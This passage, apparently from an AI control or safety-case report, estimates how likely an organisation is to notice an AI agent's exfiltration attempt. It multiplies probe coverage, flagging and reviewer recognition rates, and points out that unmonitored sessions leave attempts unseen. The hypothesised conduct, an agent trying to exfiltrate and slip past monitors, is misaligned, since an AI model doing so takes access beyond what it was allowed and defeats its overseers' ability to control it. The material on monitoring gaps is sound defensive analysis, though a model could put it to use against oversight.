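- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

The third kind of claim the illustrative organisation could make about exfiltration is that its agent has never attempted it. A late alarm still counts here, because it reveals the attempt. To notice an attempt, the organisation needs the session to be connected to the probe, the probe to flag the attempt, and a reviewer to recognise it. With the improved review process, the chance of all three is 0.90 × 0.975 × 0.99, or about 87%, so a single attempt would go unnoticed about 13% of the time. Cutting network access in the unmonitored sessions made a theft there much less likely to succeed, but it did not help reveal attempts. To support the claim, the organisation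 would have to connect those sessions to the probe, which would reduce the chance of missing a single attempt to about 3.5%.
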